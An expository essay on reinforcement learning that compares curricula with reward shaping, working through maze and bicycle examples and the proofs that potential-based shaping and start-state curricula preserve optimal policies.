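# Whether curricula leave the final objective intact, unlike reward shaping

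## What a curriculum changes and what a shaped reward changes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and a number called the reward measures how well things went. Training then makes the actions that preceded reward more likely. This works badly when reward is rare, so engineers often add extra rewards that lead toward the goal (reward shaping) or let the agent practise first on easier tasks or from easier starting points (a curriculum). A well-known danger of shaping is that the extra rewards can make some unintended behaviour earn the most reward. Curricula have a better reputation because they seem to change only the practice and leave the goal alone. How far they deserve that reputation depends on what one wants to keep the same.

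### A maze with one reward

The usual formal model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule p(s'|s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s' after action a in state s, a reward function r, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution ρ₀ over the first state of each attempt. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

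An agent moves through a maze drawn on a square grid. The state is the agent's square, and the actions are one step north, south, east or west. A step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, or *episode*, and nothing else gives a reward. Every episode starts at the entrance. Two corridors lead from there to the exit, one of 15 steps and one of 17. A third runs for ten steps to a dead end, separated from the exit only by a wall.

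A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses actions from what it observes. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with a reward that arrives after n steps multiplied by γⁿ, so that later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, at γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the short corridor in this maze gives a slightly higher return.

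The *objective*, J(π, μ), is the expected return of a policy π averaged over the *target distribution* μ, the mix of starting states or tasks on which the designers will judge the finished agent. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J, and often several tie. In the maze, every optimal policy takes the short corridor from the entrance. These policies can differ in what they would do at the bottom of the dead end without affecting their scores, because they never go there. A change to the learning problem has *policy invariance* if it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged.

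An untrained agent in this maze has almost nothing to learn from. REINFORCE, a simple learning rule, adds η·G·∇log π(a|s) to the policy's parameters for each action in an episode, where G is the return and η is a small step size. This makes actions that preceded a high return more probable. If the agent never finds the exit, G is always 0, so the updates are 0 and the policy stays random.

An agent that picks among four equally likely moves has a one in 4¹⁵ chance, about one in a billion, of walking the 15-step corridor without a mistake. In practice it reaches the end much more easily than that suggests, because it can turn round and undo its mistakes. Where mistakes can't be undone, the number of steps random play needs does grow exponentially with the length of the path. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, use the example of a path of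 N squares along a cliff, where one action moves the agent forward and the other drops it over the edge and returns it to the start. Random play needs on the order of 2ᴺ steps to reach the first reward, or about 33,000 for 15 squares and a billion for 30. Their main target was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must get down two ladders and a rope, jump over a skull and climb another ladder to fetch a key. Random play earns a reward there about once in half a million steps.

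Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, get the same kind of growth from a model they can solve on paper. Their agent picks a single number and earns an informative reward only if the number falls near a hidden target. Let d be the distance from the agent's initial average guess to the target, in units of the target's effective width (which includes the random spread of the agent's guesses). In the simplest version of the model, learning time grows roughly as exp(d²/2)/d². By their formula, starting six widths away instead of four makes learning take nearly nine thousand times as long. If the reward instead falls off smoothly with distance, every guess is informative and learning time grows only with the logarithm of the distance. In *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*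 (2026), learning time with sparse rewards is exponential in the number of spatial dimensions as well as in the squared distance.

### Two ways out

Suppose reward shaping adds a small bonus to each step that rises as the straight-line distance to the exit shrinks, up to 0.1 on a square that touches the exit. A wandering agent now gets a signal from every step, but the best policy also changes. The last square of the dead end touches the exit through the wall, so an agent that walks ten steps in and then keeps pushing at the wall gets 0.1 a step forever, for a discounted total of about 9. Leaving by the short corridor yields 0.86 plus at most 1.5 in bonuses along the way.

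*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes the same problem with a robot arm that must slide a ring down over a peg. With a reward for bringing the centre of the ring close to the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to put the ring down next to the peg and never learns to lift it over the top first.

Giving the bonus only once is safer but does not solve the problem. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards that language models write for other agents, distinguishes bonuses repeated at every step, which can favour longer episodes or a delayed ending, from one-time milestone bonuses, which cannot accumulate but can still change which route is best. In the maze, a single bonus of 0.05 for passing a landmark in the 17-step corridor is enough to do this, because the two routes differ by less than 0.02. Arbitrary changes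 to a reward may speed up learning, as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes, but they do not guarantee the same optimal policy. The known exception is *potential-based shaping*, which adds a bonus of γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for moving from s to s', where Φ is some function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

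The curriculum keeps the reward at 1 for the exit and 0 elsewhere, but changes where the agent starts. The agent first starts one step from the exit and practises until it steps out reliably. It then starts two steps away, then three. Each new square adds only one new choice, because the agent already knows the rest of the way. On their cliff path, Salimans and Chen expect on the order of N steps of learning for each of N squares, or N² in all. Their measurements match this, with learning time growing quadratically when the start moves and exponentially when it doesn't.

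For Montezuma's Revenge, researchers recorded one human demonstration, started the agent near the end of it, and moved the starting point back whenever at least 20% of attempts from there did as well as the demonstrator had. The agent maximised the game's own score throughout. It eventually played from the beginning and scored 74,500, against 71,500 in the demonstration, partly by picking up more diamonds. The method requires designers to be able to start the agent wherever they like, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible outside one.

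### What a curriculum may alter

Moving the start is the tidiest kind of curriculum, and the word covers a good deal more. Portelas, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Curriculum Learning For Deep RL*, define automatic curricula as mechanisms that adapt the distribution of training data to what the agent can currently do. Call the mix of tasks or starting states that the agent practises on at a given moment the *training distribution*. A *curriculum* is then a planned or automatic sequence of training distributions or tasks that leads to the final task. The things that may vary along the sequence include:

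- The starting states. An early example is a robot that learned to shoot a ball into a goal from close range before it tried from farther off.
- The mix of tasks. An agent might see mostly small mazes at first and mostly large ones later.
- The transition rules. In 1985 researchers taught a controller to balance a pole on a cart by starting with long, light poles and moving to shorter, heavier ones. The physics changed from stage to stage.
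- The opponents. In self-play an agent trains against present or past copies of itself, which get better as it does. For the agent an opponent is part of the transition rule, since the opponent's reply helps to settle which state comes next.
- In some definitions, the reward in the early stages.

*Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives every task in a curriculum its own states, actions, transition rule and reward function, so a curriculum can change the reward. The methods it covers range from reordering stored experience of the final task to building entirely new tasks. Vastola and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any schedule for the controllable settings of learning, such as how randomly the agent explores.

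The mix of tasks and the starting states are more alike than the list suggests. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer can include the task's identity in the state and keep it fixed for the whole episode, so that choosing a task means choosing a starting state. In the maze example, the state becomes "maze 4, square 12" instead of "square 12". This works because their policy takes the task's identity as an input, whereas an agent that cannot tell which maze it is in faces a different problem.

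### The claim and three questions about it

In its strongest form, the case for curricula is that they change the data and not the reward. The reward determines which policies are better than others, so the optimal policy for the final task stays the same whatever the agent practised on earlier. On this view, designers who use a curriculum need not worry about agents that push at walls. Klink and colleagues make a milder claim, that curricula can avoid the need for heavily engineered rewards, which risk failing to encode the intended behaviour.

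Taken literally, the claim that curricula leave the final objective intact needs correcting. The objective is an average over starting states and tasks, so an agent that practises on a training distribution ρᵢ is maximising J(π, ρᵢ), which is a different quantity from J(π, μ) even if the reward is unchanged. The set of policies that maximise it might still be the same. Florensa and colleagues state that a policy that is optimal under one starting distribution is also optimal under another, as long as the two have the same support, meaning that they give a non-zero chance to the same starting states. Practice that begins only within three squares of the exit does not meet this condition if the test begins at the entrance.

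So it helps to ask three things separately.

A method has an *every-stage guarantee* if, at every point in training, the policies that are optimal for the current practice are the same ones that are optimal for the target. Designers can then stop at any time, or leave the aid in place permanently, without having trained the agent toward the wrong objective. The maze curriculum lacks this guarantee. During the three-square stage, no episode begins at the entrance, so a policy that would go from the entrance straight into the dead end can still earn the maximum reward. Many wrong policies are therefore optimal at that stage, along with the right one.

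The *last-stage guarantee* is that the optimum is unchanged in the last stage. The early stages may have any optimum, provided training ends on the true task with the true reward, so this guarantee is much easier to get. Narvekar and colleagues nearly build it into their definition, which requires every path through a curriculum to end at one final node. Florensa and colleagues consider it desirable but not required for the practice starts to converge to the real ones, and a curriculum that stops short has to rely on the condition about supports. Reward shaping can also provide the last-stage guarantee if the designer gives the crude distance bonus for the first half of training and then switches it off.

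The task determines which policy is optimal, but neither guarantee ensures that the agent will find it. Suppose the practice squares in the maze all lie along the 17-step corridor. The agent learns that corridor backwards from the exit until it can start at the entrance and walk out every time, for a return of 0.84. The final task is the true one, and its optimum is still the short corridor. But the agent may well never discover this, because it would have to abandon a route that always works and explore another for a gain of less than 0.02.

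This is *path dependence*: the policy an agent reaches depends on what it trained on earlier, even when the final task is the same. The Alignment Forum post *path dependence in ml inductive biases* defines the term more broadly, to include the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to any detail of the training process. The model of Vastola and colleagues gives a clear example. They add an effort penalty to the target task that discourages large numbers. The agent's average return can then have two peaks, one near the target and one near zero, where the agent has in effect quit. Simulated agents that started near zero stayed there.

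The successful remedy was an exploration schedule that left the reward unchanged. It began with wide random exploration, which merges the two peaks into one, and narrowed the exploration once the agent had moved far enough toward the target. In the version with an exact solution, two peaks can exist only while the variance of the exploration plus the squared width of the target is below 4/27 of the squared distance from zero to the target. When the risk of quitting was high, schedules did poorly if they never crossed from one peak to two, or if they crossed too early, while the agent was still on the quitting side. The model is very simple, with one action per episode and a linear policy, and it leaves out the learned estimates of future reward that many real agents use.

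Designers want a curriculum to create some path dependence. If early practice left no trace, an agent moved from the maze's exit back to its entrance would do no better than an untrained one. But a habit of taking the wrong corridor can persist in the same way. How strongly early training persists seems to vary a lot. The Alignment Forum post mostly leaves open whether machine learning in general is path-dependent. One commenter thinks the answer depends on the training process, and notes that in almost any reinforcement learning paper, runs that differ only in their random seed often get quite different results.

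## A bicycle rewarded for progress: when shaping keeps the optimal policy

The best-known failure of reward shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a particular place. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned rewards on the half of each lap that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half. Ng and colleagues traced bugs of this kind to bonuses that lack the potential-based form.

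The same problem occurs in a small example with four positions in a row and the goal after the fourth. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the move from position 4 into the goal, which gives 100 and ends the episode. At position 4 the agent can also take a side road back to position 1 in one move. With no discounting for now (γ = 1), the best policy rides straight from position 1 to the goal, for a return of −3 + 100 = 97.

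Suppose the agent also receives a bonus of 3 for each of the three forward moves between positions. A lap consists of those three moves and the side road, so the agent loses 4 and gains 9, for a net gain of 5. Riding straight to the goal now returns 106, but each lap ridden first adds another 5, so the agent always does better by putting off the goal. Discounting does not help much. At γ = 0.99, with the first move undiscounted, the direct ride is worth about 103 and circling forever about 126.

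The fix is to penalize the agent for losing progress at the same rate as it is rewarded for making progress. For example, the four positions can have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with the bonus for each move equal to the potential at its end minus the potential at its start.

| Move | True reward | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 to 3 | −1 | +3 | +3 |
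| 3 to 4 | −1 | +3 | +3 |
| 4 back to 1 | −1 | 0 | −9 |
| Whole lap | −4 | +9 | 0 |

A lap now has a total reward of −4, as it did in the original task. If the goal has a potential of 0, the last move of the direct ride also gets a penalty of 9, which brings that ride's return back to 97.

When γ is below 1, the bonus must include the discount factor too, so the formula is γΦ(s') − Φ(s) rather than Φ(s') − Φ(s). At γ = 0.99, the four bonuses of a lap are 2.97, 2.94, 2.91 and −9. The −9 comes last, so it is discounted the most. After discounting, the bonuses sum to 2.97 + 2.91 + 2.85 − 8.73 = 0.

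### Two proofs

Ng and colleagues' theorem extends this from one loop to every Markov decision process. Let M be a process with reward R, and M' the same process with reward R + F, where F is the potential-based bonus. Then M and M' have the same optimal policies.

Their proof uses the optimal Q-function. Q*(s, a) is the expected return of an agent that takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

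Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a') ]

E averages over the next state s', and max picks the best next action a'. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s') inside the brackets and take it away again inside the maximum, which changes nothing overall:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s', a') − Φ(s')) ]

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, R + F, so Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of M'. When γ is below 1, that equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task. In each state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action doesn't change.

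Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a second argument that needs no Bellman equation. Follow one run of the agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Φ for each state between the first and last is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so after T moves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run never ends and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero and the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so it can't change that total. Jenner and colleagues compare this to a conservative force field in physics, where the energy needed to get from one point to another does not depend on the route.

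### Every policy shifts by the same amount

The second proof yields more than the theorem, because it never assumes that the agent acts optimally. For any policy π, good or bad, the shaped objective J' is the true one minus a constant:

J'(π, μ) = J(π, μ) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The average here is over the starting states in the target distribution μ. Every policy loses the same amount, so shaping preserves both the ranking of policies and the gaps between them. A policy 0.01 short of the best in the shaped task is also 0.01 short in the original. Near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, as Ng and colleagues point out.

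This is useful because training rarely finds an optimal policy. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) therefore suggest in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that it may be prudent to preserve the entire order of policies, not just which ones are optimal. Suppose the designers of the maze with three corridors add a reward for pushing at the wall of the dead end. Seen from the entrance, it is worth 0.85 in all, compared with 0.86 for the short corridor and 0.84 for the long one. The optimal policies from the entrance still take the short corridor, so the change has policy invariance. But pushing at the wall now beats the long corridor, so an agent that has discovered only those two options would abandon a working route to the exit. No potential-based bonus could rank the wall above the long corridor in this way.

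Potential-based shaping therefore provides a strong form of the every-stage guarantee. At any point in training, a policy that scores higher on the shaped task also scores higher on the true task, by the same margin. But the guarantee is relative to the task's own reward, so if that reward already favours the wrong behaviour, the shaped reward will too.

### Whether any other bonus is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any bonus that is not potential-based may lead to suboptimal policies, unless the designers can assume something more about the task. Such a bonus adds up to different totals along some pair of endless routes from the same state. Someone could then build a task in which the agent must choose between these two routes, and the true reward favours the one with the smaller bonus by less than the difference in bonuses. The bonus then reverses the choice.

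So the form is necessary for designers who know nothing about the transition rule, but most know something about it. For instance, they may know that the task takes place on a grid and that no single move can carry the agent from one end to the other, without knowing where the walls are. The original proof did not cover this case, because it allowed any state to follow any other. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based bonuses remain the only safe ones under this kind of partial knowledge, as long as the possible transitions allow the agent to control which of two next states it reaches.

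Designers who know the transition rule completely have more freedom. Skalse and colleagues identified all the reward changes that keep the optimal policies in one fixed environment. The designer may assign any value Ψ(s) to each state. The expected value of the new reward plus γΨ(s') must then equal Ψ(s) for every action that was optimal before and be less than Ψ(s) for every other action. The designer chooses how much less, so the order among the inferior policies can change.

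This is of limited practical use because the designer must know the optimal actions in advance, and someone who knows them has little need to train an agent. It also depends on one particular transition rule. A reward change that preserves the optimal policy in a simulator can alter it when the floor is more slippery, whereas a potential-based bonus preserves the optimal policy on any floor.

### Endings, changing potentials and advice

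The cancelling argument relied on a run that never ends. In an episode of T moves, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. For example, suppose a pit beside the maze's exit ends the episode without any reward, and the designers give the pit a potential of 2 because it is near the exit. An agent that walks 15 steps and drops into the pit keeps a bonus of about 1.7, twice what it would get by leaving through the exit.

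The remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode can end. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this includes the state in which a time limit cuts a training episode short. The agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses it on its next move, so if the episode ends first, any nonzero potential is never subtracted.

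The early proofs also assumed that a state's potential never changes, which would rule out potentials that improve during training. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) removed this restriction. Its bonus for a move that starts at time t is γΦₜ₊₁(s') − Φₜ(s), where each state keeps the potential it had when the agent arrived there. The discounted amount added when the agent enters a state is then subtracted when it leaves, so the sum cancels as before.

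Many people who could advise a learning agent would find it hard to express their advice as a potential, and would rather just reward the moves they approve of. A 2015 extension called dynamic potential-based advice was meant to convert any such bonus into a potential automatically, but it ran into trouble. The method lets the potential Φ depend on the action as well as the state, and learns a Φ for which γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) matches the adviser's bonus. After the cancelling, −Φ(s, a) remains. Because this term differs between actions, the agent ought to add Φ(s, a) back before comparing them. The method's inventors argued that the agent could skip this step if Φ started at zero everywhere.

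Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The term left over at time t is the current potential, Φₜ(s, a), not the one that training started with. Once Φ has settled, the agent's bonus is the adviser's bonus, so the agent maximises the true reward plus that bonus.

Their test used a two-by-two grid, a reward of 1 at the goal, a discount factor of 0.3 and an adviser that gave 1 for each move away from the goal. From one square away, reaching the goal earns 1, but moving away and back indefinitely earns 1 immediately and again on every second move, for a discounted total of about 1.10. Agents trained with the 2015 method never settled on the optimal policy, even when they explored more, while agents that added the current potential back did find it.

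The correction removed the harm, but it also made agents with a helpful adviser learn more slowly than agents without any advice. The method learns Φ from the advice with its sign reversed, so Φ grew increasingly negative for the recommended moves, and adding back its latest value subtracted more than the earlier bonuses had added. Nobody had noticed that bad advice could change the optimum because the original experiments had used only good advice. Behboudian and colleagues instead left the reward alone and let advice bias the agent's choice of actions, with a weight that fades to zero during training.

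### What the guarantee is worth in training

The theorem doesn't specify which potential to use, and a potential that preserves the optimal policy can still be useless to the agent. Ng and colleagues suggest approximating V*(s), the return an optimal agent would get from state s. If the potential equals V* exactly, every optimal action has an expected shaped reward of 0 and every other action has a negative one, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. In one of their tests, on a grid where each move gave a reward of -1 and succeeded 80% of the time, they estimated V* as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

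Most early tests used grids or similarly simple systems. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot with ten leg joints to run at commanded speeds. They compared a basic reward alone, the basic reward with direct bonuses for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs, and the basic reward with the same three terms in potential-based form. Ten runs of each ended with broadly similar performance. The potential-based version learned only slightly faster and ended with a slightly higher basic reward, but its runs were more consistent, with a variance of 0.95 against about 2 for the other two.

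The larger benefit was that potential-based bonuses were easier to tune. When Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each bonus from a tenth to ten times its normal value, the potential-based terms were far less sensitive to the change than the direct ones. Large direct bonuses made the robot pursue them at the expense of running, and the one for an upright body was especially harmful because runners naturally lean and sway. Robots with the direct height bonus ran at an average height of 0.596 metres, almost exactly as instructed, while those with the potential-based version averaged 0.639, which is roughly what one would hope for if the bonus guides learning without becoming part of the goal.

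Shaping can change the result of training even when it leaves the optimum unchanged. Robots trained on the basic reward alone tended to run with their legs turned inward. This gait probably helped them avoid falls early in training, but it persisted and hurt them in fast turns. Adding the potential-based terms corrected it. If the optimum was the same, or nearly so, the terms must have changed which policy training reached.

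Jeon and colleagues dropped the discount factor from the shaping term because training was unstable with it, but they still discounted returns by γ = 0.99. They acknowledge that this technically gives up policy invariance. Their bonus, Φ(s') − Φ(s), equals the proper potential-based bonus, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), plus (1 − γ)Φ(s'). The robot therefore also received a direct bonus equal to one hundredth of the potential of each state it reached.

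The proper formula can penalize progress, which may explain the instability. At γ = 0.99, moving from a potential of 0.900 to 0.905 is progress, but the bonus is 0.99 × 0.905 − 0.900, or about −0.004. Müller and Kudenko show that any continuous potential gives some small steps a bonus with the wrong sign, and a robot that chooses a new action a hundred times a second takes many small steps. The errors cancel over a whole run, but a learner reacts to individual bonuses long before the run ends.

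The guarantee's drawbacks can also outweigh its benefits. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) returned to Montezuma's Revenge, the Atari game with very rare rewards. Agents often learn it with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, which is not potential-based and can lead them to seek out danger for its own sake. Several methods convert such a bonus into a form that preserves the optimal policy, or phase it out. None of those that Forbes and colleagues tested did better than the unmodified bonus.

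One of the methods gives the agent bonuses throughout the episode and subtracts them all on the last move. To cancel them exactly, the final penalty has to make up for the discounting in between. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 received a thousand moves before the end requires a final penalty of about 23,000. A learner would have difficulty learning from a penalty that large, which is probably part of the problem.

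Forbes and colleagues propose a method that adjusts a bonus only when it would change which actions are best under the true reward, and then only enough to prevent that change. The bonuses can depend on the agent's actions in ways that no potential function can represent. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method beat both the safe alternatives and the unadjusted bonus. However, the ideal version uses the true optimal values, and during training the agent has only its own estimates of them.

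Even a perfect potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's initial estimates of action values. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the exact V* as its potential on a 25-by-25 grid. When its initial estimates were all 1 or all −1, it had not found the optimal policy after 100,000 steps. With estimates of 1, every action it tries turns out worse than estimated, so it has to try them all, often repeatedly. With estimates of −1, the first action it tries looks better than the untried ones, even if it is a bad one. Initial estimates of zero worked much better. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some common algorithms, a fixed potential has the same effect as changing the initial estimates.

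Rescaling the potential does not solve this. The move into the goal earns the goal's reward minus the potential of the state before it. If that reward is 1 and the potential is much above 1, reaching the goal looks like a loss at first. Müller and Kudenko instead add the same constant to the potential of every state except those where an episode ends. If the constant is b/(γ − 1), each ordinary move earns b more. They choose b to offset the agent's starting estimates and the task's usual reward per step.

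By the theorem, no such constant can affect which policies are optimal, but the choice of constant had a large effect on what agents learned. In a grid task with a reward only at the goal, for each of three sets of starting estimates, only the matching constant led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, the potential was the car's speed and each step gave a reward of −1. Only the agents with b = 0 or b = 1 solved the task reliably, and those with b = 1 did best.

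The correction has a side effect when every step gives a reward of −1 and episodes have a time limit. On the grid, with γ = 0.95 and starting estimates of zero, it lowers all the potentials by 20, and the agent gets those 20 back when the episode ends, whether or not it has reached the goal. Some runs got stuck returning to squares where an earlier episode had timed out. With unlimited training they should eventually have recovered, since the shaping had not changed the optimal policy.

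The guarantee is most valuable when the guidance is easy to obtain but unreliable. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the same two researchers, Müller and Kudenko, derived the potential from a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. They gave the model a short description of a robot's task and pairs of camera images, and asked which image in each pair was closer to the goal. They then trained a scoring function on the answers to serve as the potential, limiting its range to between 0 and 0.9 so that reaching the goal would always give a net positive reward. As the scores improved during training, the researchers recalculated the bonuses for all stored experience.

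They used small open models with 8 and 16 billion parameters. The models' accuracy on seven tasks ranged from 48% for opening a drawer to 75% for opening a microwave, compared with 49.5% for always choosing the first image. The 16-billion-parameter model chose the second image at least 80% of the time. Even so, the potential-based agents learned faster than agents with only the task's own reward, though only slightly faster on the two tasks where the answers were no better than chance. For pressing a button, where accuracy was 59%, the potential-based agents also beat agents trained with a hand-designed reward.

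A rival method added the same kind of learned score directly to the task's reward. It did about as well on two tasks, but on three others it interfered with learning and could lead to worse policies.

Müller and Kudenko then replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate, and ran the door-opening task 20 times at each setting. Learning clearly sped up once at least 60% of the answers were correct. When most answers were wrong, the potential drew the agents away from the goal, and early in training they tended to do worse than agents without shaping. But even when every answer was wrong, the agents learned to open the door.

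## Moving the starting point: when a curriculum keeps the optimal policy

A curriculum that only moves the starting point adds no bonuses to the reward, so there are none that need to cancel out. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalises this idea. Each round of training replaces the original distribution over starts and goals with a new one, but keeps the transition rule and the reward the same. If the goal also stays fixed, the agent maximises the same returns, averaged over a different distribution of starting points.

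Changing an average can change which policy maximises it. In a fully observed task this doesn't have to happen, because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. An agent on the fifth square of the maze's short corridor should keep walking towards the exit, whether it came from the entrance or started the episode on that square.

### One policy for every start

Let V^π(s) be the expected return of policy π from state s, and V*(s), as before, the best that any policy can get from there. In a finite, fully observed problem, a single policy achieves V*(s) from every state, so the same policy can be best from both the entrance and the dead end. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) credit this theorem to Bellman and Dreyfus (1959) in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*.

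The textbook *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms* (2022) builds that policy directly in its proof. In each state s, π* takes the action a with the largest Q*(s, a), which equals r(s, a) + γE[V*(s')].

Now take any policy that starts in s. After its first action it lands in some state s₁, and from there it can't get more than V*(s₁), because what happens next depends only on s₁ and not on anything earlier. Since π* picks the first action that makes the total largest,

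V*(s) ≤ E[ r₀ + γV*(s₁) ]

when π* chooses the action. The same inequality holds for V*(s₁), V*(s₂) and so on. After n substitutions,

V*(s) ≤ E[ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV*(sₙ) ]

with π* choosing every action. The last term shrinks to zero as n grows, and the rest becomes the return of π*. So π* earns at least V*(s) from s. By definition no policy earns more, so it earns exactly V*(s).

The result for curricula takes one more line. Let p be the training distribution over starting states. For any policy π,

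J(π, p) = Σ p(s)V^π(s) ≤ Σ p(s)V*(s) = J(π*, p)

so π* is optimal whatever p is. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, describes such a solution as "insensitive to the choice" of starting distribution. Moving the start can therefore never make the right policy worse than a wrong one, as the distance bonus did when it made pushing at a wall more profitable than leaving the maze.

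The every-stage guarantee also requires that policies that are suboptimal on the target be suboptimal under p. A policy maximizes J(π, p) only if V^π(s) = V*(s) at every start that p can produce, because no policy can exceed V*(s) at one start to make up for a shortfall at another. So if p gives every target start a positive probability, every policy that is optimal under p is also optimal on the target.

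Practice is a stricter test than the target if it also includes starts that the target lacks. It then excludes policies that leave perfectly from the entrance but would get stuck if they started in the dead end. The two sets of optimal policies are identical exactly when practice and target have the same possible starts, which is the condition Florensa and colleagues gave. Extra starts can remove some correct policies from the set, but they never remove π* or add a wrong policy.

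### Where the proof can fail

The optimal policy π* has to act differently in any two states where the best actions differ. If two such states look the same to the agent, it must use the same rule in both, and how often each appears in training can then determine which state the rule works better in.

Time limits can hide part of the state in this way. Suppose an agent stands at a fork with a small reward two steps to the left and a large one five steps to the right. With plenty of time it should go right, but with only three steps remaining it should go left. This is why the textbook's theorem for fixed-length tasks gives a policy that depends on the step number as well as the state. According to the textbook, practitioners often include the time in the state itself.

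The agent must also be able to choose its action in each state without affecting its choices in other states. A table with a separate entry for every state allows this. A neural network with too little capacity can represent only a restricted class of policies. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the policy in a restricted class that does best from the practice starts may do poorly from the real ones.

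The argument holds even without complete freedom, as long as the class contains one policy that is optimal from all the starts in use. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies this to language models. A model that rarely solves a hard problem trains partly on the bare problem and partly from the opening portions of correct solutions, which serve as starting states nearer the answer. If some policy in the model's class would produce those solutions, any policy that maximises the combined objective also maximises the score on the bare problems. The training updates still differ from those of ordinary training.

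Curricula break the coverage condition more often than any other, usually by design. Suppose a second maze has a north and a south entrance, each 15 steps from the exit, and the agent will be tested equally often from each. During practice, episodes start only at the north entrance. A policy that earns 0.86 from the north but walks in circles and earns 0 from the south is then optimal during practice, but averages only 0.43 on the target task.

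More practice of the same kind won't correct this. In the simplest table-based version of policy-gradient training, Agarwal and colleagues show that the update to the preference for action a in state s is proportional to

d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a)

Here d(s) is the share of the agent's discounted time spent in state s. A(s, a) is the *advantage* of action a, meaning how much the agent would gain by taking a once and then returning to its usual policy. If the agent never visits a state, d(s) is zero there and nothing changes, however large the advantage.

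A final stage that starts from both entrances restores the objective. Circling in the south now lowers the agent's average return by 0.43, so a policy that does this is no longer optimal. The agent still has to learn the way out from the south, but if the two routes join near the exit, it already knows the last part.

*FlashRFCL* (2026), a method for training simulated robots, has a second stage for this purpose. The first stage moves the start backwards along recorded demonstrations, which yields a policy that works near the demonstrated states. The second draws a set of starts from the true starting distribution, adds the demonstrations' own starting states, and practises most on those where it estimates that the policy has most to learn. This mix still differs from the true starting distribution, but by the argument above that matters little for the optimum, as long as the practice includes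 the states on which the designers will judge the robot.

### Practising a task more is like paying more for it

The case for curricula is that they change the data and leave the reward alone. For a curriculum over tasks, this distinction is partly a matter of bookkeeping. Let c be a task, μ(c) its share of the target mix and p(c) its share of practice. Then

J(π, p) = Σ p(c)V^π(c) = Σ μ(c) · [p(c)/μ(c)] · V^π(c)

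V^π(c) is an expected sum of discounted rewards, so multiplying every reward in task c by p(c)/μ(c) multiplies V^π(c) by the same factor. Training on the mix p therefore has the same objective as training on the target mix with each task's rewards rescaled by p(c)/μ(c). If the designers show the agent small mazes three times as often as they appear in the target mix, this has the same effect on the objective as tripling the reward for leaving a small maze.

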